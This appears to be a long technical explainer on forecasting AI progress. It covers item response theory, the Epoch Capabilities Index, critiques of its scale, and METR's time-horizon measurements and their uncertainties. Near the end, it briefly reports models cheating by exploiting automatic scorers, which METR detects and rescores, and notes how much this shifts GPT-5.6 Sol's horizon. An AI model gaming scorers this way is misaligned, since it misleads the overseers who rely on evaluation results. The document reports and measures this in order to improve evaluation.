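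## Placing models and benchmarks on one ability scale

Linking tests in pairs uses only the models with scores on both, and errors add up with each link. A forecaster can instead estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test in one calculation, using whatever scores exist. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with dozens of benchmarks and gives each model a single number. Its method comes from item response theory, which examination boards use to compare students who took different exams.

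### Item response theory

In the standard version, a test-taker of ability θ answers an item of difficulty b and discrimination a correctly with this probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a is 1, a test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a test-taker two units above succeeds 88% of the time. If a is 2, these rates rise to 88% and 98%.

θ, a and b have to be estimated from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each test-taker, a column for each item and often many empty cells. A program starts with guesses for all the unknown numbers, calculates how probable the actual answers would be, and adjusts the numbers until those answers are as probable as possible. An item gets a high difficulty if able test-takers often miss it, and a test-taker gets a high ability for solving difficult items. These estimates depend on each other,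 but overlap in the table makes it possible to work out both. For example, two students who never sat the same paper can still be compared if other students sat both.

Discrimination also determines how much we learn about ability from an answer. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, describes the item information curve as a graph of how precisely an item measures at each level of ability. The information is a²·p(1−p), where a is discrimination and p is the chance of success. It peaks where ability equals difficulty, and the peak is higher and narrower when a is large.

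If all items have the same discrimination, the formula becomes the Rasch model, in which one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, lists other reasons why statisticians give this model a special status, such as that a test-taker's total score contains all the information about ability in their answers. Chess ratings use nearly the same formula, with an opponent in place of the item. Real items usually differ in discrimination, though, so most applications give up the Rasch model's properties and estimate a separate discrimination, *a*, for each item.

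### Whole benchmarks as items

Ho and colleagues used the same equation, score = σ(α(C − D)), for a model of ability C, with a whole benchmark in place of an item and the slope α in place of discrimination. They used overall scores because they wanted to include as many benchmarks as possible, and many do not publish results for each item.

The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores are missing. The data exclude models with fewer than four scores, because such models do little to connect the benchmarks. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself with consistent settings and took the other scores from developers and other leaderboards, whose harnesses differ.

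The fit estimates 179 abilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes by minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. It has only about five scores for each unknown number, while an examination board may have thousands of answers to each question. The fit explains on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

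Benchmark scores alone do not determine the scale. Suppose a model has an ability of 2 and a benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1, so the predicted score is 73%. Adding 10 to both the ability and the difficulty gives the same prediction, as does doubling both and halving the slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, the common-sense reasoning test WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, which fixes the scale's zero point and unit. They repeated the fit with other benchmarks as the anchor, and the abilities changed very little.

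On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, OpenAI's o1 has 2.28 and GPT-5 has 2.65. These values are meaningful only in comparison with others on the scale. The ratio between two gaps does not depend on the anchor, so the formula implies that the step from GPT-4 to o1 was bigger than the step from o1 to GPT-5, whichever anchor is chosen.

### The index today

The public index began with nearly 40 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, with scores for 264 models released since 2023. Epoch AI has also changed the method. According to its *Methodology*, two models now anchor the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model's ability, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed.

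In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported scores of 159 for Claude Opus 5 and 161 for Claude Fable 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both. Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September. The best score had risen by 17 points in the 13 months since GPT-5.

Epoch AI estimated that the best models gained about 8.2 points a year before early 2024 and about 15.5 a year afterwards, according to the trade blog Tech Jack Solutions. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates a gain of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

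Scores from separate versions of the index are comparable only if many models and benchmarks appear in both. Anthropic has built its own version from Epoch AI's code, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to an online summary headed *Epoch AI*. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's numbers are on a different scale.

### How fast ability has risen

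Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models that set a record when they came out, and found that ability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is very roughly 13 to 16 points a year on today's scale.

To check how far this rate depends on the choice of benchmarks, they dropped some at random, refitted everything and repeated this 100 times. The median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of period matters more. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.46.

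They also checked whether developers inflate the results by tuning models to the benchmarks they advertise. Estimated abilities were only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers had reported than on the others. This gap equals less than three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps that large.

Fitting a single straight line misses a change in the rate of progress. When Ho and colleagues allowed the line to bend once, the bend fell in spring 2024 (April in their text, March in a caption), and the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just short of the twofold threshold at which they would have declared an acceleration.

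The threshold is not very reliable. In tests on simulated data with a known history, the method usually raised an alarm within two to three months when progress doubled in speed. But it also raised one in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed, and this false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method catches every real doubling, an alarm raises that chance to only about 40%.

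The simulated data were also easier to work with than real data, because Ho and colleagues had benchmark difficulty rise steadily and discarded scores near 0% and 100%, which cause most of the problems in practice.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) provides better evidence. It fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it had not seen. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first reasoning model came out in September 2024, months after the bend that Ho and colleagues found. But they estimated the bend from so few record-setting models that its date could easily be off by several months, so the dates do not rule out Epoch AI's explanation.

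Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, and found that it slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They chose that date as the worst case. As a rough reconstruction, a line that starts at GPT-4's 1.60 in March 2023 and rises 0.35 units a year reaches 2.45 by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 2.65. The miss of 0.2 units equals about four months of progress at the average rate. Putting all benchmarks on one scale gives a forecaster a longer trend, but extending that trend is still direct extrapolation, and nothing in the earlier trend showed that a new training method was coming.

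### From ability to time horizons

Since a unit of ability has no everyday meaning, Ho and colleagues converted it into METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They fitted the conversion on about 60% of the models with a METR result and tested it on the rest:

time horizon = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

The index matched METR's time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85 (the share of variation explained, where 1 is perfect). Scores on GPQA Diamond's science questions gave 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath gave 0.97, but from only about ten models. Any two quantities that both rise with each new generation of models will correlate well, so 0.85 is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the index's list of benchmarks, so some of the future agreement between the two will come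 from this overlap.

The paper's main text gives a doubling time of about 5 months for the time horizon at a rate of 0.55 units a year, but a footnote gives about 4 months. The footnote is right, because a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year, which is a doubling every 4.1 months. A 5-month doubling would need a rate of 0.45, the bottom of the interval.

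The long-range forecast needs even more care because it is unclear how long its weeks are. Ho and colleagues extended the trend to about 4.4 units in October 2028 and translated this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of 181, which makes sense only in minutes. At 4.4 units it gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 round-the-clock weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The 17 weeks therefore seem to be round-the-clock weeks, calculated from a slightly higher ability. They would equal about 71 working weeks, so a reader who took them for working weeks would understate the forecast fourfold.

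Small differences in the rate also lead to large differences in the forecast. Three years at 0.69 units a year, the rate since the bend, would add about 0.42 units more than three years at 0.55, which makes the forecast horizon nearly five times as long.

### Whether the ceiling has gone

Epoch AI's launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, calls the index "Saturation-proof" because models remain comparable after individual benchmarks saturate. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the index has no maximum score. Both statements are true of the formula, which puts no upper limit on C. But C is estimated from bounded benchmark scores, which limit the precision of the estimate.

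How precisely a benchmark score places a model on the ability scale depends on the benchmark's slope. *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so a model's score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 ECI points. The first ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and the same rise takes about 13 points.

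In Epoch AI's current method, the random noise in a score is largest at 50% and shrinks towards both ends, in proportion to √(p(1−p)). Dividing this noise by the rate at which the score rises with ability gives the error in the ability estimated from one score:

error in ability ≈ 2s / (α·√(p(1−p)))

Here s is the noise at a score of 50%. The next table assumes that s is 10 points on both benchmarks.

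| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Error in ECI points | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Error in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 49% | 5.0 | 48% | 1.9 |
| 160 | 76% | 5.9 | 96% | 4.6 |
| 167 | 85% | 7.0 | 99% | 9.3 |

ARC-AGI measures a model with an ECI of 145 much more precisely than WeirdML does, but a model with an ECI of 167 less precisely. Combining many benchmarks reduces the error, but only if enough of them are of suitable difficulty for the newest models. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after rescaling for lucky guesses and known errors in the answer keys. If designers stopped making harder tests, the best models would eventually have too few scores in that range to get an ECI.

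When a hard benchmark is new, most models score close to zero on it. These scores fall on the flat bottom of the benchmark's curve, where they change little with ability. Ho and colleagues say that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, and that these estimates are much more uncertain than the rest.

When models score near zero on a test, a one-point change in one score can greatly alter the test's estimated difficulty. Suppose two models with abilities of 2.30 and 2.65 score 2% and 4% on a new test. The formula gives a slope of about 2.0 and a difficulty of about 4.2. If the better model had scored 5%, the slope would be about 2.7 and the difficulty about 3.7. That one-point change lowers the estimated difficulty by almost half a unit, or about ten months of progress.

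The leading model's estimated ability can shift in the same way. Suppose it scores 30% on the newest test, where all other models score about zero, and 99% on the older ones. Adding 5 ECI points to both the model's ability and the new test's difficulty leaves the predicted 30% unchanged. On ARC-AGI, the same 5 points raise the expected score of a model at 167 from 98.9% to 99.6%, which is too small a change to notice. The scores therefore determine the model's ability relative to the new test's difficulty fairly well, but not how far either lies above everything older. As more models score near the middle of the new test's range, the fit becomes more stable, and earlier estimates can change. Epoch AI warns that a model's ECI may shift slightly even when its own scores haven't changed.

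The index has no maximum score, but it still suffers from the ceiling effect. A forecaster should treat the latest point as the least certain. Epoch AI's interval shows only part of that uncertainty, because Epoch AI calculates it by assuming that the logistic curve is correct.

### What goes into one number

Because the index uses overall scores, it depends on how designers divide questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty doubles the weight of its questions in the fit without adding any information. The split would make no difference if the index used each answer separately, as ordinary item response theory does.

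The current list counts FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 as separate benchmarks, as it does the first two versions of ARC-AGI and two versions of the computer-use test OSWorld. The tests in each pair differ in difficulty, which may justify keeping them separate, but a developer whose models are strong in mathematics still benefits more than it would if FrontierMath counted once. Epoch AI avoids the most obvious double counting by using only the corrected version of a FrontierMath test when a model has taken both the original and the corrected one.

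The weights matter because models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on the image-based GeoBench, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. They read this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different skills. They also cite an analysis of essentially the same data that found a second dimension, separate from general capability. Its author called this dimension "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

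A single score averages a model's abilities across fields, and the average changes when the mix of benchmarks does. If Epoch AI adds several hard coding tests, models that are good at coding will rise relative to the others even though no model has changed. Epoch AI's *Overview* mentions separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics, which help with this problem. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 was two points behind Claude Fable 5 on the general index and level with it on software engineering. For forecasts about one field, that field's index is a better choice if there is one, although it rests on fewer benchmarks.

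### What one unit means

Epoch AI says the ECI scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

The next table uses Ho and colleagues' formula to show the same steady progress in both units. It starts at an ability of 2.10, about the level of GPT-4.5.

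| Year | Ability | Gain over the year | Time horizon | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10 | – | 0.4 hours | – |
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.55 | 3 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 2 | 3.20 | 0.55 | 23 hours | 20 hours |
| 3 | 3.75 | 0.55 | 175 hours | 152 hours |

The same models improve at a constant rate in the first unit, while in the second each year's gain is more than seven times the previous year's. Whether progress is "linear" or "exponential" therefore depends on which unit measures ability itself.

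Benchmark scores give little help in choosing between a logistic and a clipped-linear curve. When Ho and colleagues repeated their fit with a clipped-linear curve, the R² was 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the logistic, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points with either. But the choice of curve changes the estimated size of improvements. On the clipped line, going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark is the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 60%, while on the logistic it is twice as large.

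More drastic changes of unit can fit the data exactly as well. Measuring ability as E = e^C instead of C, and redrawing each benchmark's curve to match, leaves every predicted score unchanged but turns a steady gain of 0.55 a year in C into growth of 73% a year in E. The only reason to prefer C is the assumption that all benchmark curves have the same shape and differ only in position and width. In E, the curves have different shapes.

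### Lewis's objection

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "this release was a big leap" need an interval scale, on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement. Temperature has such a scale in degrees Celsius, but he thinks AI capability has none.

Lewis separates two links in any measurement, one from the test score to the skill the test measures and one from that skill to what people care about. Even if both links are weak, a higher score is some evidence of a better model. But the size of a gap in scores shows how much better the model is only if both links are almost perfect. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but nobody would call them 50% better.

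Lewis compares the ECI to IQ. Test designers force IQ scores into a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only by definition. The ECI's logistic curve likewise makes its steps equal by definition. Lewis considers the choice between the logistic and similar curves a minor problem because it would not change the broad picture. ECI values have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so the trend looks much the same even without the sizes of the gaps.

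Lewis's main worry is that people design benchmarks around the models available at the time. If AI progress were slowing but each new benchmark separated models over a narrower range of ability, small improvements would produce large gains in score, and the trend could still look steady. Fitting the scale can distinguish this from steady progress only by assuming that all benchmarks have the same curve shape, and Lewis sees no reason why tests of chess, science and programming should. Statisticians can drop the assumption by using Mokken scaling, but that method only ranks the models, without meaningful distances between them.

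The Rasch model, at the other extreme, requires all benchmarks to have equal slopes. If designers could build such a set, each unit of ability would multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. On the ECI, by contrast, 5 points multiply the odds by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI. Lewis argues that even with equal slopes, the unit would measure how well models answer benchmark questions, and that general capability could be almost any increasing function of that.

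Lewis applies this to the speed-up of 2024. Around then, designers released many new benchmarks focused on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Using Epoch AI's code, he found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the fit's penalty on large values. The index may have tilted towards what the new models do best, which could explain part of the acceleration. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, showed no acceleration, which fits his account. He suspects a similar effect in METR's data, so he does not count the two trends as independent evidence.

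Lewis himself says this is far from conclusive. Benchmarks may really have become steeper, and the fit may have accounted for that correctly. Old tests may also have shallow slopes because recent models score close to the maximum, which leaves little data to fit a curve to. Ho and colleagues randomly dropped benchmarks, but this doesn't settle the matter either, since every random subset contains the same shift towards reasoning tests after 2024.

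### How much survives the objection

The best reply is that forecasters do not need equal units for much of what they want from the index. Switching to any other scale that keeps the models in the same order does not change the dates on which the frontier passed each level. Ho and colleagues estimated that the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is less than five months of progress at 0.55 units a year. That lag in months would be the same on any such scale, even if the gap in units changed.

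Epoch AI publishes a chart that converts any ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark, so forecasters can still predict scores and check them against later results. These predictions are typically off by about 10 points, and they are least reliable on new benchmarks whose difficulty is still uncertain. One reader commented under Lewis's essay that temperature scales are not self-evident either, and that researchers keep the measures that predict outcomes they care about.

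A sudden speed-up is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gradual one. A suitable smooth scale can turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line. But switching between smooth scales stretches the gains just before and just after a bend by almost the same factor, so a line that suddenly becomes twice as steep will do so on every smooth scale. Lewis's account of 2024 therefore requires a kink in the scale itself, at the level of ability where the reasoning tests replace the older benchmarks.

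Weaker models could show whether the scale has a kink, a level of ability at which progress only seems to speed up. Open-weight models and small models reached the same levels of ability later than the frontier did. If the scale has a kink, their progress should seem to speed up whenever they reach that level, but if AI progress really sped up in 2024, their trends should bend at about the same date as the frontier's. The test is imperfect, because developers often train smaller models on the output of larger ones, but it would need no new benchmarks. A second check would estimate each model's ability using only benchmarks older than the model, so that designers could not have fitted the tests to it.

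Lewis makes a stronger case about the size of individual leaps. With the data from before 2023 included, Ho and colleagues put GPT-3 at about 1.0, GPT-4 at 1.6 and GPT-5 at 2.6. That makes the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 more than one and a half times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had the opposite impression. Ho and colleagues suggest that people noticed the later step less because many other models came out in between, or that the data on early models are too sparse. Lewis argues that the sizes come from the assumptions of the fit and need not match anyone's sense of progress. Benchmark scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right, so a forecaster who writes that the next model will be "another GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" has predicted a set of benchmark scores, not an amount of capability.

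## Time horizons and the length of the longest tasks

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Unlike a capability index, it therefore has a unit that does not depend on the models. The definition allows horizons of weeks or years, but METR has to estimate them from a finite set of tasks, and by early 2026 the best models could do nearly all of those tasks.

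### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the procedure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

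Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average made timed attempts at the tasks. The study used more than 800 of these attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. The researchers had no timed attempts to use for 21 tasks, so they estimated the lengths themselves.

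Each model attempted each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands and see the results. An automatic scorer marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at roughly human performance.

The last step fits a logistic curve to each model's passes and fails:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the probability of success is 50%. Item response theory uses the same equation, but with a difficulty estimated from the models' own answers instead of the logarithm of human time. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed results most probable. Tasks from a large family of similar ones get less weight, so that one kind of task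 doesn't dominate the fit.

Solving the equation for t gives the length at which a model succeeds with any chosen probability p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR first published a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, whose 80% horizon was 27 minutes. At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times the 80% horizon. That ratio is 10.7, so β is ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.58. Each doubling of a task's length therefore multiplies the odds that the model fails by about 1.5. The next table extends the same curve to higher success rates.

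| Success rate | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The 99% figure is absurdly short because it depends on the shape of the curve and hardly at all on data. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would require many more very short tasks, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

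A model with a 50% horizon of a given length can reliably solve some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time. Human time is therefore only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model. Doubling the human time may not always add the same amount of difficulty for a model either, as Fithian (2026) found for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

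Kwa and colleagues computed a confidence interval by resampling the task families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times and refitting the curve to each sample. If the chosen tasks happen to be easier for models, every model's horizon rises together, so they trust the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any one model.

### Where the ceiling returns

Time horizons have no upper limit, but METR has no task longer than 30 hours. While a model fails most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it succeeds half the time falls within the range tested, with data on both sides. Once the model solves more than half of even the longest tasks, that length is beyond the range, and the estimate depends on extending the fitted curve past the data.

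The next table shows the effect for two invented models, using a curve drawn through their success rates on 2-hour and 16-hour tasks.

| Model | Success on 2-hour tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 60% | 25% | 3.5 hours |
| Weaker | 60% | 30% | 3.9 hours |
| Weaker | 60% | 35% | 4.6 hours |
| Stronger | 80% | 55% | 23 hours |
| Stronger | 80% | 60% | 38 hours |
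| Stronger | 80% | 65% | 86 hours |

A ten-point change in the success rate on the 16-hour tasks shifts the weaker model's time horizon by about an hour and the stronger model's by 63 hours. A success rate of 60% on 30 tasks has a standard error of about 9 points, so chance alone could produce a ten-point change.

The fitted time horizon is the one that makes the observed results most probable. If a model solves every task, a longer horizon always makes the results more probable, so there is no finite estimate, just as a perfect score has no finite logit. If a model passes every task up to eight hours and fails every longer one, the best-fitting curve is a vertical drop, which fits equally well anywhere between the longest task passed and the shortest one failed.

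A perfect record supports a lower bound on a model's time horizon. Suppose a model passes ten out of ten tasks that each take about 20 hours. With 95% confidence, its success rate on tasks like these is at least 74%, so its 50% horizon is longer than 20 hours, but the ten passes don't give an upper bound.

### Time Horizon 1.1

METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, partly to raise this ceiling. The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human time of 53 others, mainly where a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

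The longer tasks narrowed the intervals for the best models. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate with the first task set to 2.3 times with the new one. But people had completed only 5 of the new set's 31 long tasks under timed conditions, compared with 6 of the 14 in the first set. METR estimated the length of the other 26 in the new set, and the intervals don't account for error in those estimates.

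The new tasks also changed the horizons of models that METR had already measured.

| Model | First version | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

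From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew 54-fold on the first version of METR's measurements and 91-fold on version 1.1. The estimated doubling time since 2023 is 165 days on the first version and 131 days on version 1.1. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means 26% more doublings per year. The estimated doubling time since 2019 is 196 days on both versions. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because METR reused its old estimates for models released before 2023.

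METR also moved to a different software system for running the tests. It checked the effect by running five models on the old tasks in both systems. The horizons moved in both directions, from 94 to 78 minutes for o3 and from 122 to 164 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so METR attributes most of the changes in the table to the tasks and to chance. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, which naturally produces a slightly different trend. Both versions measure tasks in human time, which was supposed to spare forecasters the problem of linking one test to the next, but GPT-5's horizon still rose by more than an hour when the tasks changed.

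The new ceiling did not last. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes version 1.1 as nearly saturated, about a month after its release.

### How the curve affects the longest horizons

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. The procedure had included a penalty on β², commonly used to keep estimates from becoming extreme, which made every curve slightly too flat. This lowered the estimated 50% horizons of weak models, whose curves cross 50% among the shortest tasks, and raised those of strong models, whose curves cross 50% near the longest tasks. For example, a model that solves 80% of 2-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 20 hours if β is 0.6 and 32 hours if β is 0.5.

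The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes, although its task results were the same. The long-run trend barely moved. Poleg, who charts METR's results file on his website, gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, using 26 models up to April 2026.

METR then tested how much other choices matter by fitting the same results in eleven other ways. A known weakness of the logistic curve is that it predicts a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models sometimes do. These few failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% time horizon and shortens the 80% horizon.

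METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results are strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The 50% horizon that forecasters use can therefore fall when a model near the limit of the task set improves.

Some of the eleven alternatives to METR's usual method allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, some give all models the same slope, and some assume no particular curve. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it from the rest. The logistic curve with a single slope for all models predicted best. Several others, including METR's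 usual method, did about as well as one another.

This test can compare the curves only at lengths where METR has tasks. The curves differ most beyond the longest tasks, where a curve's good record on shorter tasks is weak evidence of its accuracy.

### The choice of tasks and their true length

METR thinks the choice of tasks causes more uncertainty than the choice of method. The set has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, so the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length strongly influence the results. METR's confidence intervals, which account for this, often extend a factor of two in each direction, and most alternative methods gave answers within them.

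One of METR's checks supports this view. About 15% of the tasks are public, so METR recalculated the horizons from the private ones alone. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, a larger drop than any alternative curve produced. A handful of tasks from RE-Bench, the machine-learning benchmark, caused this drop of almost five hours. Opus 4.6 solved one of them on every attempt, while its predecessor had never solved it. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are real and reflect a particular strength in optimisation problems.

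*How to game the METR plot*, an online essay, had made a similar complaint about the first version of the task set. It counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then mattered most, and argues that solving one more of them almost guarantees that a new model will continue the trend. That is too strong, since a new model can also do worse on other tasks, but the count shows how few results supported the most-watched part of the trend.

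I don't think the choice of tasks and the choice of curve are really separate, though. The curve matters so much for Opus 4.6 because METR has too few tasks that the model fails. The intervals have the same limitation, because they come from redrawing the existing tasks at random, which can never produce a 50-hour task. So an upper limit beyond 30 hours also comes from the curve.

METR is least sure about the human times. It estimates from tasks with several successful attempts that 80% of individual times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The researchers' own estimates are slightly less accurate, with 80% within a factor of four. This noise probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high.

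METR tried two corrections. Capping task lengths at eight hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. The other, SIMEX, adds extra noise to the task lengths, records how the horizons change and extrapolates back to zero noise. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes with only the private tasks. METR warns against relying on these figures because the extrapolation is uncertain. For the best models, METR cannot rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

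Another flaw in the human times has the opposite effect. A task's length is calculated only from the times of people who finished it, and on the longer tasks of the original study, 272 of 558 attempts failed. If the people who failed would have needed more time than those who succeeded, the recorded lengths are too short. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for the failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The two corrections are similar in size and might roughly cancel, but nobody has applied both to the same data.

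The same analysis found that the doubling time is much more robust than the horizons. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but none of the variations changed the doubling time by more than 10%. Multiplying every task's length by the same number multiplies every horizon by that number and does not change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would distort the trend. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, for example, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

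A horizon also depends on whose time it measures. METR's contractors started each task with no knowledge of the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own software problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. If the same ratio applied to Claude Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon would be between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours for someone who already knew the project.

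### Estimates beyond 16 hours

METR's longest tasks now do little to constrain time horizon estimates for the newest models. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an upper limit more than twice the length of METR's longest task. Lee explains that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and harder ones it can't, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. Its estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical accident.

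The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat* goes further and argues that the intervals are too wide to separate models that obviously differ, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is a fair criticism of short-term comparisons. But a lucky choice of tasks favours all models together, so two models tested on the same tasks can differ reliably even if their intervals overlap.

In May 2026, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. On the same day, METR added a notice to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. "At least" is appropriate for a model near the ceiling, but a forecaster can't plot the estimate as an ordinary point. Treating it as exactly 16 hours would bias the trend downwards, and leaving it out would discard evidence of a long horizon. Fitting it as a lower limit avoids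 both errors.

Cheating makes the longest horizons even less certain. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting the automatic scorer instead of doing the work. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for such cases, and changes the score where necessary. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if detected cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours under another method. The highest figure is at least nine times the length of the longest task in the set. Depending on the method, the model's horizon could be slightly shorter than Claude Opus 4.6's or more than 20 times as long. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

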